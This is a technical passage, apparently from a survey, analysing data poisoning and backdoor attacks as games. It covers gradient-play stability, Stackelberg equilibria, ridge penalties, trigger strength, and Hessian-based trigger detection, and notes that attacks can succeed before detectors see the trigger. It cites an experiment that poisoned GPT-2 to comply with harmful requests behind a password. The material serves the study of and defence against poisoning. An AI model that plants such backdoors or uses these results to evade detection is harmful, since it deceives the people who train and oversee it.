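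*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the server chooses how much weight to give each participant's update, while malicious participants try to maximise the effect of a backdoor. On two collections of traffic-sign images, the defence held the attack success rate to about 1.1–11%, compared with 23–76% for two earlier methods. The defence also uses a statistical test for unusual updates and a record of each participant's past behaviour, so these figures do not isolate what the equilibrium analysis contributes.

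### When a richer model worsens the equilibrium

Handina and Mazumdar's theorem shows that a learner can do worse with a larger model family even when the game has exactly one equilibrium. The theorem assumes a stronger form of Rosen's condition, in which the product $(g(u)-g(v))^\top(u-v)$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\|u-v\|^2$. This condition rules out multiple equilibria, so the harm does not come from players preparing for different ones.

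The proof starts at the equilibrium and moves the learner's weights slightly. Since the learner was already at its best reply, the move itself barely hurts it. The move also changes the opponent's reply, and if the weights move in the right direction, that change helps the learner more than the move hurts it. The learner cannot normally exploit this in simultaneous play, because once the opponent has adjusted, the learner has an incentive to move back. Removing the models that create this incentive from the family makes the better outcome an equilibrium.

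Handina and Mazumdar also work through a regression in which the learner moves second, the order they associate with data poisoning. The true outcome is $\beta^\top x$, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. A population shifts all its reported inputs by the same vector $e$ in order to raise the average prediction, and the learner then fits the shifted data. With a linear model, the best fit gives an average prediction of

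$$\frac{e^\top\beta}{1+\|e\|^2},$$

which is largest when $e$ points along $\beta$ and has length 1. The learner's expected squared error is then $0.5\|\beta\|^2$.

If the learner is given one more feature, $\exp(-\|x\|^2)$, the larger model fits at least as well for any given shift, since it can always set the new weight to zero. But the new feature cancels small shifts well. By their formulas, a shift of length 1 now raises the average prediction by only about $0.2\|\beta\|$, compared with $0.5\|\beta\|$ before. The population responds by shifting its inputs by about 3.4, where the new feature is less effective, and the learner's error rises to about $0.78\|\beta\|^2$. The linear model's error against that shift would be even higher, at $0.92\|\beta\|^2$, but the population would not choose that shift against a linear model.

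In a second example, which is closer to a protest, a population controls a share $\alpha$ of the data. It objects to the learner's use of certain features and replaces its data with random noise if the learner uses them. With two classes, the noise then adds at least $\alpha/2$ to the error rate. If a classifier without those features would err on 10% of honest data, the learner is better off giving them up once $\alpha$ exceeds 20%. This comparison includes errors on the noise, so a learner that counts only errors on honest data would have less reason to give up the features.

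Neither result gives the learner a practical way to choose the smaller family. The proof constructs that family from the opponent's cost function, which a learner facing a real attacker would rarely know.

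## Theorems on whether gradient steps reach the equilibrium

When a game meets Rosen's condition, players who follow their gradients in very small steps reach the only equilibrium from any starting point. Most poisoning games do not meet it, and the theorems for them are mostly local, meaning that they cover play that starts close to a resting point. A resting point is a pair $(w,x)$ at which both players' gradients are zero, so neither player moves. Every Nash equilibrium in the interior of the players' choice sets is a resting point, but a resting point need not be an equilibrium, because a player's gradient is also zero at a minimum of the payoff it wants to maximise.

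### Play near a resting point

Suppose both players step at the same time, each using the other's last choice:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w f(x_t,w_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma\eta\,\nabla_x b(x_t,w_t).$$

As before, $f$ is the learner's loss and $b$ the attacker's cost. The number $\gamma$ is the attacker's step size divided by the learner's. Let $e_t$ be the deviation of $(w_t,x_t)$ from the resting point. Close to that point, each gradient is nearly a linear function of the deviation, so

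$$e_{t+1}=(I-\eta J_\gamma)\,e_t,\qquad J_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{ww}f & \nabla^2_{wx}f\\[2pt] \gamma\nabla^2_{xw}b & \gamma\nabla^2_{xx}b\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this matrix is the game Jacobian from the previous section, with each player's own curvature on the diagonal and the cross-derivatives off it. In ordinary gradient descent, the matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. In a game, the two cross blocks can differ, and in a zero-sum game they have opposite signs. The eigenvalues can then be complex, in which case play rotates around the resting point as it approaches or leaves it.

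One step multiplies the part of the deviation that belongs to an eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1-\eta\mu$. Play returns to the resting point if this factor has absolute value below 1 for every eigenvalue. Since

$$|1-\eta\mu|^2=1-2\eta\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)+\eta^2|\mu|^2,$$

the condition is $\eta<2\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)/|\mu|^2$ for every $\mu$, a limit that Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove for zero-sum games. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, all sufficiently small steps converge. If any real part is zero or negative, no step size satisfies the condition.

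In a zero-sum game with one weight and one input, write $A=f_{ww}$ for the learner's own curvature, $B=-f_{xx}$ for the attacker's and $C=f_{wx}$ for the cross-derivative. Then

$$J_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\-\gamma C&\gamma B\end{pmatrix},$$

and both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when the trace and the determinant are positive:

$$A+\gamma B>0,\qquad AB+C^2>0 .$$

When each player depends strongly on the other, the second inequality is easier to satisfy, but the dynamics also rotate more, which lowers the limit on the step size.

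### Cycling in the product game

The simplest game with rotation has joint loss $wx$, which the learner minimises over $w$ and the attacker maximises over $x$. The only resting point is $w=x=0$, and it is a Nash equilibrium. Neither player has any curvature of its own, so $A=B=0$ and $C=1$, and the eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. With infinitely small steps, play would circle the equilibrium for ever. With steps of any real size it spirals outward, because

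$$w_{t+1}^2+x_{t+1}^2=(w_t-\eta x_t)^2+(x_t+\eta w_t)^2=(1+\eta^2)(w_t^2+x_t^2).$$

At $\eta=0.1$ the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a step, or 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Each joint step follows the tangent of the current circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside that circle however small $\eta$ is. A smaller $\eta$ only slows the outward spiral.

Alternating steps remove the outward drift. If the learner moves first and the attacker then responds to the new weight, the quantity $w^2+x^2-\eta wx$ stays constant. For $\eta<2$, this keeps the iterates on an ellipse, so they remain bounded but don't converge to the equilibrium. Their averages over time do converge. Each of the learner's steps changes $w$ by $-\eta x$, so the sum of $x$ over $T$ steps is $(w_0-w_T)/\eta$. This sum is bounded, so the average of $x$ shrinks like $1/T$.

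In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) study games in which each player divides probability among a finite number of options. They show that if the players take gradient steps in turn, with a small constant step size, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ when some equilibrium gives every option positive probability. If no equilibrium does, the same rate holds once play is close enough to one. They credit Bailey and colleagues (2020) with the result for unconstrained games. For simultaneous steps, the proven rate is only $1/\sqrt{T}$, and a computer search for worst cases suggests that no better rate is possible. A learner can use the averaged weights if its model is linear, but in a neural network the average of two good sets of weights may be a bad one.

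Curvature in each player's own variable turns the circling into convergence if the step size is small enough. A simultaneous step multiplies areas in the plane of $w$ and $x$ by $(1-\eta A)(1-\eta B)+\eta^2C^2$, whereas an alternating step multiplies them by $(1-\eta A)(1-\eta B)$, without the interaction term $\eta^2C^2$. When the eigenvalues are complex, the deviation from equilibrium grows or shrinks at each step by the square root of the area factor. With $A=B=0.1$ and $C=1$, simultaneous steps converge only for step sizes below 0.198, although a learner facing curvature 0.1 on its own could use any step size below 20. At $\eta=0.5$, the deviation grows by about 7% per step under simultaneous play and shrinks by 5% under alternating play.

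Such curvature usually comes from a quadratic penalty. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, adds one to each player's payoff in rock-paper-scissors, which gives the game the strong form of Rosen's condition. In the product game, a penalty on one player is enough for local stability. If the learner has a ridge penalty of strength $\rho<2$ and the attacker has no penalty, simultaneous steps converge whenever $\eta<\rho$.

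Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one, also affects cycling. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, prove that alternating steps are more stable than simultaneous ones in simple games. They then get convergence in a difficult toy problem by making the momentum negative, so that each player partly undoes its last move. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) compares alternating and simultaneous updates with ordinary positive momentum, using randomly generated games that satisfy its theorem's assumptions. In three games with 100 dimensions, alternating updates converged faster at the same settings. In two games from another set, alternating updates converged while simultaneous ones diverged.

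Alternation cannot rescue a resting point where $AB+C^2$ is negative. The deviation then grows along one direction without rotating, whichever player moves first.

### A worked example

The next game is an illustration, small enough to check by hand, and does not model any particular attack. The learner fits a line through the origin to one example with label $y=1$. The attacker moves the input $x$ away from its original value $x_0$, at a cost of strength $c$. The learner minimises and the attacker maximises

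$$\tfrac12(wx-1)^2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}w^2-\tfrac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2 .$$

To compare different settings at the same input, choose $x_0$ so that play rests at $x=1$. The learner's gradient is zero there if $w=1/(1+\rho)$, and the attacker's is zero if $x_0=1+w(1-w)/c$. The second derivatives at the resting point are

$$A=1+\rho,\qquad B=c-w^2,\qquad C=2w-1 .$$

With $\rho=0.25$, the weight is $w=0.8$, so $A=1.25$ and $C=0.6$. The table gives the results when both players use the same small step size.

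| $\rho$ | $c$ | $x_0$ | $w$ | $B$ | $A+B$ | $AB+C^2$ | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.81 | Nash, stable |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 1.11 | 0.185 | not Nash, stable |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.8 | −0.34 | 0.91 | −0.065 | not Nash, unstable |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | not Nash, stable |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.1 | Nash, stable |

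When the penalty for moving the input is large ($c=1$) and the learner's weight is 0.8, the attacker's payoff has a single peak at $x=1$. Neither player can gain by changing its own choice, and play that starts near this pair of choices returns to it.

At $c=0.5$, the attacker's payoff is at a minimum. If the learner kept $w=0.8$, the attacker would gain by moving $x$ in either direction, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. Gradient play still returns to it because the learner refits when $x$ moves, which lowers the attacker's payoff by more than the attacker gained.

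An attacker who moves first and foresees the refitting would also stay, at least against small changes. The learner's best reply to $x$ is $w=x/(x^2+\rho)$, which leaves the attacker with

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\rho}{2(x^2+\rho)}-\frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2 .$$

With $\rho=0.25$, the second derivative of $\phi$ at $x=1$ is $0.352-c$, which is negative at $c=0.5$. The point is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader, but not a global one. The attacker's payoff is 0.074 at $x=1$ and 0.118 at about $x=0.18$, where the input is so small that the penalised learner barely fits it. Small gradient steps from $x=1$ would never reach that better point.

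When the moving cost is only $c=0.3$, refitting no longer offsets what the attacker gains by moving. The determinant is negative, so play moves away from the point along one direction, whatever the ratio of step sizes. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance along that direction grows by only about 0.7% a step. Play that starts slightly above $x=1$ drifts to another, stable resting point near $x=1.13$.

The ratio of step sizes does matter at $c=0.5$. The determinant condition holds for every ratio, but the trace condition is now $1.25-0.14\gamma>0$. The equilibrium is unstable if the learner's step is smaller than about 11% of the attacker's ($0.14/1.25=0.112$). The attacker's gradient pushes the attacker away from $x=1$, and only the learner's refitting brings it back, so the players spiral outward if the learner reacts too slowly.

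The last three rows of the table show that ridge regularisation can either stabilise or destabilise the resting point. At $c=0.3$, the point is stable with no penalty, unstable at $\rho=0.25$ and stable again at $\rho=1$. The unstable range runs from about 0.17 to 0.81. A stronger penalty raises the learner's curvature $A$, and by shrinking the weight it also raises $B$. But it reduces the learner's responsiveness to the attacker, $C$, which stabilised the game without a penalty. At moderate penalties, the drop in $C$ outweighs the increases in $A$ and $B$.

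This comparison keeps the resting input at $x=1$, so the original input $x_0$ differs between the three cases. If $x_0$ stays at 1 instead, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.25 moves the resting point to about $x=0.07$ and $w=0.28$. That point is a stable Nash equilibrium, but the model there predicts 0.02 for an example whose label is 1, so a learner could gain stability while losing nearly all its accuracy.

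### Stable points and Nash equilibria

The case $c=1$ is an instance of a general theorem that every strict local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. A local Nash equilibrium is strict if each player's own curvature is positive in every direction. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proves the theorem for equal step sizes, and the result holds for any ratio of step sizes.

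The proof takes a few lines. Let $H_w$ and $H_x$ be the two own-curvature blocks, let $M$ be the learner's cross block, and suppose $(p,q)$ is an eigenvector of $J_\gamma$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. Multiplying the eigenvalue equation on the left by the conjugate transpose of $(p,q/\gamma)$ gives

$$p^*H_wp+q^*H_xq+\big(p^*Mq-q^*M^\top p\big)=\mu\big(\|p\|^2+\|q\|^2/\gamma\big).$$

The bracket on the left is purely imaginary, because the cross blocks have opposite signs. The other two terms on the left are real and their sum is positive, so $\mu$ has a positive real part.

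The converse is false. Mazumdar and colleagues construct a family of zero-sum games whose only resting point is stable even though it puts one player at its worst choice, as happens to the attacker in the example at $c=0.5$. They regard such points as undesirable artefacts of the players' algorithms. So a learner that sees its training settle cannot conclude that the attacker has no better choice.

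Outside zero-sum games, even strict Nash equilibria can be unstable. For example, the spam filter in the previous section, with one legitimate email that both players want to score low, has three equilibria when both penalties are 0.1, including $w=x=0$. At zero, each player's own curvature is 0.1 and both cross-derivatives are $\tfrac12$, so the matrix of these derivatives has determinant $0.01-0.25=-0.24$. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play with small enough steps avoids equilibria of this type from all starting points except a set of zero volume. Because the players share the loss here and each penalty depends on only one player's choice, both are in effect descending the same function. By another of their theorems, play that converges must end at a local minimum of this function. Its two minima are the outer equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the players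 reach.

In games without a shared function, gradient play need not converge to any point. In one two-player game, it follows the van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle. With three players, the same construction can produce the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. Cycles and chaos are relevant to targeted and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker shares some but not all of the learner's goals.

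### The total gradient

An attacker who anticipates retraining needs to know how the learner's best reply $w^*(x)$ changes with the data. The reply satisfies $\nabla_w f(x,w^*(x))=0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{wx}f+\nabla^2_{ww}f\,\frac{dw^*}{dx}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx}=-\big(\nabla^2_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{wx}f .$$

The attacker's payoff $a(x,w^*(x))$ changes with $x$ directly and also through the learner's reply. Its total gradient is

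$$Da=\nabla_x a-\nabla^2_{xw}f\,\big(\nabla^2_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla_w a .$$

In an indiscriminate attack, the payoff $L(V,w)$ does not depend directly on the poisoned points, so the first term is zero. Plain gradient play uses only that term, so it never moves the points. The attacker's rows of the game Jacobian are all zeros, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are those of the learner's Hessian, together with one zero for each number the attacker controls.

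The second term contains the whole attack. With a ridge penalty, it is

$$Da=-\nabla^2_{xw}L\,\big(\nabla^2_{ww}L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\nabla_w L(V,w),$$

where $L$ without arguments is the training loss. Reading from the right, the validation gradient gives the change in weights that would do the most harm, the inverse Hessian accounts for how easily the weights move in each direction, and the cross-derivative translates this into a change of the poisoned inputs.

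In the earlier example with 99 honest measurements averaging 0 and one poisoned value $z$, the learner's curvature is $1+\lambda$ and the cross-derivative is $-1/100$. The validation gradient is $w$, so the total gradient is $w/\big(100(1+\lambda)\big)$. At $z=10$ this is 0.001 without a penalty and 0.00025 with $\lambda=1$. The penalty halves both the learner's response to $z$ and the distance $w$ has already moved, so the attacker's incentive falls to a quarter but stays positive.

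The total gradient also leads to a local test for Stackelberg equilibrium. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium, a term from Fiez and colleagues, is a point that meets three conditions when the attacker leads. The total gradient is zero, the learner's Hessian is positive definite, and the attacker's payoff curves downward in every direction once the learner's reply is taken into account. In a zero-sum game the last condition requires

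$$\nabla^2_{xx}f-\nabla^2_{xw}f\,\big(\nabla^2_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{wx}f$$

to be negative definite. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, arrived independently at the same conditions for zero-sum games, under the name of strict local minimax points.

With one weight and one input, the test becomes $A>0$ and $AB+C^2>0$, and the second inequality is also the determinant condition for stability. If play with equal step sizes is stable, $A+B$ is positive too, so at least one player has positive curvature, and the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with that player as follower. Fiez and colleagues use this to argue that some stable points outside the Nash equilibria have more merit than earlier researchers recognized. They also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second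 tries to distinguish them from real ones. Simultaneous gradient play sometimes settled at Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there.

A leader can also use the total gradient for its steps while the follower keeps taking plain gradient steps. In a zero-sum game this removes the rotation. The leader's total gradient does not change to first order when the follower moves, so one of the cross blocks is zero and the eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. In the example at $c=0.5$ they are 1.25 for the learner and 0.148 for the attacker. Fiez and colleagues prove that every stable point of these dynamics in a zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Their guarantee is weaker for other games, including those where the attacker has a separate validation objective, because play may converge to a stable point that is not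 an equilibrium.

### Time-scale separation

Players who do not use total gradients can still reach a Stackelberg equilibrium if one of them learns much faster than the other. The fast player stays close to its best reply, so the slow player gets nearly the same payoffs as a leader who anticipates that reply. Jin and colleagues prove that, as the ratio of the follower's step size to the leader's grows without limit, the stable points of a zero-sum game become exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria, except in degenerate cases where the follower's Hessian is singular.

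Fiez and Ratliff replace the infinite ratio with a finite one. They show that each differential Stackelberg equilibrium is stable at every ratio above a threshold, which they compute as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives. In the worked example with the attacker leading at $c=0.5$, the threshold is 0.112, the 11% found earlier. They also prove that any other resting point that is stable at equal step sizes becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough, again under a condition that excludes degenerate cases.

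One of their examples shows how equal step sizes can mislead. It combines two separate scalar games, so each player controls two numbers. In the first game the minimising player's own cost has positive curvature and its opponent's has negative curvature, and in the second the signs are reversed. The combined resting point is stable at equal step sizes, but it is not a Stackelberg equilibrium for either order of moves, because each player has a direction in which it sits at its worst choice. The first game is stable only if the maximising player's step is less than twice the minimising player's, and the second only if it is more than half. Equal steps satisfy both conditions, and a large enough difference in either direction violates one of them.

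The player who moves second (the follower) has to be faster. Jin and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game in which the learner commits to a classifier and the attacker then perturbs the inputs, so the attacker has to be faster. When a poisoner publishes data before training, the learner is the follower and has to be faster. Developers already come close to this when they retrain a model to convergence on whatever data they have collected. If an attacker adjusts its data during training, neither player is necessarily much faster than the other.

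Fiez and Ratliff trained generative adversarial networks on two image datasets and found that using larger steps for the second network could improve the results, but the best ratio of step sizes depended on how strongly they penalised that network's gradient. They also extended their convergence theorem to noisy gradients, such as those computed from a random batch of examples, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

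All of these guarantees are local, and Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the region from which play converges may be arbitrarily small and that a large ratio does not exclude cycles. Jin and colleagues also show that when the learner moves first, its best commitment may not be a resting point. In their example, the learner chooses $w$ to minimise $0.2wx-\cos x$, and the attacker chooses $x$ to maximise it. At $w=0$ the attacker has two equally good replies, $x=\pi$ and $x=-\pi$. Any other weight raises the attacker's payoff from one of them, so $w=0$ is the learner's best commitment. But the learner's gradient there is $0.2\pi$ or $-0.2\pi$, depending on the reply, and a gradient step in either case moves the weight away from zero.

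The matching game from the first section, with loss $\tfrac12(x-w)^2$ and both choices between $-1$ and $1$, has the same difficulty. The learner's safest choice is again $w=0$. If play starts with $x$ slightly above $w$ and both players take equal steps, they move upward together until $x$ reaches 1. The learner then catches up, and play ends at $x=w=1$ with a loss of zero. The attacker could raise the loss to 2 by jumping to $-1$, but its gradient never points in that direction.

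### Convergence in large neural games

Local theorems don't establish whether training gets near an equilibrium. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) give conditions under which it does for neural networks. In their games, each player controls the weights of its own two-layer network, and the two networks' outputs determine the payoffs. The joint loss is non-convex in the weights but convex in the learner's outputs and concave in its opponent's, a structure known as hidden convexity. They prove that alternating gradient steps, started from suitable random weights, come within any distance $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium with high probability, in a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Simultaneous steps can diverge in the same class of games.

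The main difficulty in the proof is showing that, throughout training, a moderate change in a network's weights can still produce a small change in its outputs. Very wide networks have this property at random initial weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the total distance that alternating play travels to show that the weights never move far enough to lose this property. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the input dimension, whereas the corresponding theory for a single learner requires only linear growth. With all constants set to 1, a thousand examples in a hundred dimensions would require ten million hidden units.

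Poisoning, where one player chooses a network's weights and the other chooses its training data, does not fit these assumptions. The theorem requires an opponent with its own network, a strongly convex penalty on that network's outputs, and an interaction that is linear in each player's outputs. A poisoner instead changes the inputs of the learner's network, and the loss depends on both players' choices through that network. A second theorem in the same work lets the players choose inputs to two random networks with fixed weights. They reach a Nash equilibrium to within $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows roughly like $1/\epsilon$. This setting is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because no network retrains in response.

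A different line of research drops the assumption that the attacker takes gradient steps. It measures regret, the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' regrets grow more slowly than $T$ in a zero-sum game with convex losses, their average choices approach an equilibrium. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, show that when both players follow the prescribed algorithm ("honest play"), the sum of their regrets stays below a constant however long the game lasts. This holds in bilinear games and in games where each player's loss is strongly curved in its own choice. Under dishonest play, the opponent can make any choices, and the learner's own regret in a bilinear game can grow like $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's average regret can then be of the order of 0.01, compared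 with 0.0001 under honest play.

The guarantee for dishonest play fits the case of an attacker better, but it protects the learner less than it may appear to. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed weights on the data it received, including the poisoned part. A learner can therefore have almost no regret and still do badly on clean data, just as the single weight in the measurement example fits its 100 values well but is still off by 0.1. The guarantee also assumes losses that are convex in the weights, which excludes neural networks.

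Neural networks also often violate the assumptions of the local theorems. A network with more weights than training examples usually has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, so the learner's Hessian has no inverse. The reply $w^*(x)$ is then not unique, the total gradient is undefined, and the results on time-scale separation do not apply. A ridge penalty fixes this near a minimum of the unpenalised loss, because no curvature there is negative and adding $\lambda$ makes every curvature positive. The predicted reply then depends on $\lambda$, which an outside attacker may not know.

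The eigenvalue test also assumes that the resting point lies in the interior of the choice sets, which conflicts with a hard poisoning budget. An attacker who gains by moving its inputs ever farther will end at the edge of the budget, where its gradient is not zero. If the gradient pushes every poisoned input against its limit and the learner's own Hessian is positive definite, small deviations die out, because the attacker stays where it is and the learner faces an ordinary minimisation problem. In that case the size of the budget determines the damage, and the curvature of the attacker's payoff has little effect on whether training settles.

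## Solvable models of regularisation and input curvature

Linear and kernel regression have a formula for the weights that best fit any dataset, so we can calculate how much damage a given amount of poisoned data does and how a regularisation penalty changes that damage. The theorems on existence and stability do not establish either. In the models below, the attacker moves first and the learner fits the data it receives, so each formula describes the learner's best reply to a fixed attack. The attack is always a backdoor with false labels.

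### Poison fraction and ridge strength

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) studies a learner that fits labels of $+1$ and $-1$ by linear regression with a ridge penalty. The inputs have $d$ independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels are unrelated to the inputs, so a model trained on clean data puts new inputs in either class equally often. The attacker picks examples labelled $-1$ that make up a share $\theta$ of the training set, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each input and changes its label to $+1$. Here $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger.

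When examples far outnumber features, two averages determine the fit. The average of input times label is $\theta\alpha v$, since the honest examples cancel out, and the average of $xx^\top$ is $I+\theta\alpha^2vv^\top$. The ridge solution is

$$w=\big(I+\theta\alpha^2vv^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\theta\alpha v=\frac{\theta\alpha}{1+\lambda+\theta\alpha^2}\,v,$$

so the average output for a new input with the trigger is

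$$\alpha\,w^\top v=\frac{\theta\alpha^2}{1+\lambda+\theta\alpha^2}.$$

This grows in proportion to $\theta$ while poison is rare. As $\theta\alpha^2$ grows, it levels off at 1, the label of the poisoned examples.

Granziol and Flynn use random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, to cover the harder case where $d$ is comparable to the number of examples $n$. Their formula has the same form but is twice as large. Without a penalty it gives $2\theta\alpha^2/(1+\theta\alpha^2)$, so a strong trigger would produce an average output near 2 from examples labelled 1. The factor of 2 is an error. Their proof drops a term because the original labels are balanced, but the trigger appears only on examples originally labelled $-1$, so the term does not vanish. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula, which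 gives the lower value for this case. The error doesn't change how the output depends on $\theta$ or $\lambda$.

The average output alone does not determine how often the attack succeeds, because weights fitted to a finite sample also contain noise. The output for a triggered input follows a bell curve with mean $\alpha w^\top v$ and standard deviation $\|w\|$. The attack succeeds when the output is positive, which has probability

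$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,w^\top v}{\|w\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A ridge penalty shrinks the numerator and the denominator together. Take $d/n=0.013$, the value for MNIST, with $\theta=1\%$ and $\alpha=3$. With the corrected mean and Granziol and Flynn's formula for the noise, the average output is 0.083 without a penalty and the attack succeeds 75.8% of the time. Setting $\lambda=1$ roughly halves both the output and the noise, and success rises slightly, to 76.8%. However strong the penalty becomes, success never falls below its starting value, and it approaches 77.7%.

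Ridge regularisation halved the attacker's influence in the first section's measurement example because the size of the learner's output mattered there. A classifier, however, uses only the sign of its output, which doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, Granziol and Flynn found that *weaker* weight decay (the ridge penalty as applied in network training) reduced attack success when learning rates were normal and poison was rare. The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 77.24% of triggered images at a learning rate of 0.03 and on 2.38% at 0.01, though the smaller rate also reduced accuracy from 88.90% to 84.85%.

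A ridge penalty can weaken a trigger more when the data vary unevenly. If the variance along $v$ is $s^2$ instead of 1, the average output becomes $\theta\alpha^2/(s^2+\lambda+\theta\alpha^2)$. For a weak trigger, $\lambda=0.1$ lowers this output by about 9% when $s^2=1$ and by about 91% when $s^2=0.01$. The penalty therefore shrinks the response most along directions in which honest data hardly vary, which are also the directions most exposed to attack. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction of least variance, and saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network.

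### Triggers that are too strong

The attacker can train with a different trigger strength from the one it will use later. A sticker on a real stop sign has a limited size, but nothing forces the attacker to use the same size in the training images. If the later strength is fixed, what matters is the weight the learner gives to the trigger direction, $\theta\alpha/(1+\lambda+\theta\alpha^2)$. This weight rises with the training strength $\alpha$ up to

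$$\alpha^*=\sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{\theta}}$$

and then falls, because the learner needs only a small weight to fit a very conspicuous trigger. With 5% poison the peak is at 4.5 without a penalty and at 6.3 with $\lambda=1$.

Flynn and colleagues prove that such a peak exists in a more realistic model, where the two classes have different means, and for other convex losses such as logistic loss. They also trained a ResNet-18 to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart with 5% poison. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. A strong trigger makes the mislabelled images easy to separate from the rest, so they distort the model less.

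Here the attacker has a best choice even though there is no penalty or limit on how far it moves inputs. In the measurement example, it always gained by moving them farther.

### The Hessian with respect to inputs

A learner who suspects poisoning can inspect the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs, which describes how the loss curves when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's curvature in its own variables is this Hessian with the sign reversed. For a linear model with loss $\tfrac12(w^\top x-y)^2$, the Hessian is $ww^\top$ at every input. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is $\|w\|^2$, with an eigenvector along $w$. As poison turns $w$ towards $v$, this eigenvector increasingly resembles the trigger.

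The Hessian with respect to the weights reveals much less. In linear regression it is the average of $xx^\top$, which contains no labels, so flipping labels does not change it. In the example above, the trigger adds only $\theta\alpha^2=0.09$ along $v$, too little to stand out because random sampling alone spreads the eigenvalues between about 0.79 and 1.24.

Granziol and Flynn compared the weight Hessian and the input Hessian on MNIST. They put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and labelled those images 0. A linear classifier trained on this data lost little accuracy, falling only from 88.24% to 87.75%, but it classified 79.8% of test images with the cross as 0. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian hardly changed, while that of the input Hessian grew substantially, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the cross. When they blurred test images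 around the eigenvector's ten most intense pixels, the poisoned model gave the same answer as a clean one for 86.8% of images with the cross.

The trigger stands out because nothing else can explain the false labels. When a learner adds a feature to a least-squares fit, the feature's weight is

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{x_{\text{new}}^\top e}{\|r\|^2},$$

where $x_{\text{new}}$ lists the feature's values across the training set, $e$ is the error left by the old features, and $r$ is the part of the new feature that the old ones cannot reproduce. Relabelled images leave large errors, all in the same direction, and the trigger is present exactly where they occur. For a one-pixel trigger on MNIST, this theory predicted that adding the pixel would reduce the mean squared error by 0.850429. Refitting the model reduced it by 0.850399.

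But an attack can succeed before its trigger is visible in the top eigenvector. In the random-label model, success depends on $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v$. At $\alpha=3$ the cosine is 0.23, so only about 5% of the eigenvector's squared length lies along the trigger, yet the attack's success rate has already risen from 50% to 76%. At $\alpha=10$, a cosine of 0.2 would give 98% success. Granziol and Flynn observed a similar lag in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the trigger faded from the top eigenvector at poison fractions where the attack still worked. In a small test, they also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to comply with harmful requests containing a password. Poisoning raised the password's tokens from below 30,000th place in the eigenvector to between 57th and 97th, which is still too low to lead a defender to the password without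 other clues.

### Kernel ridge regression

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, which most networks do not. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, therefore moves to kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that still has an exact solution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all the training inputs:

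$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad c=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

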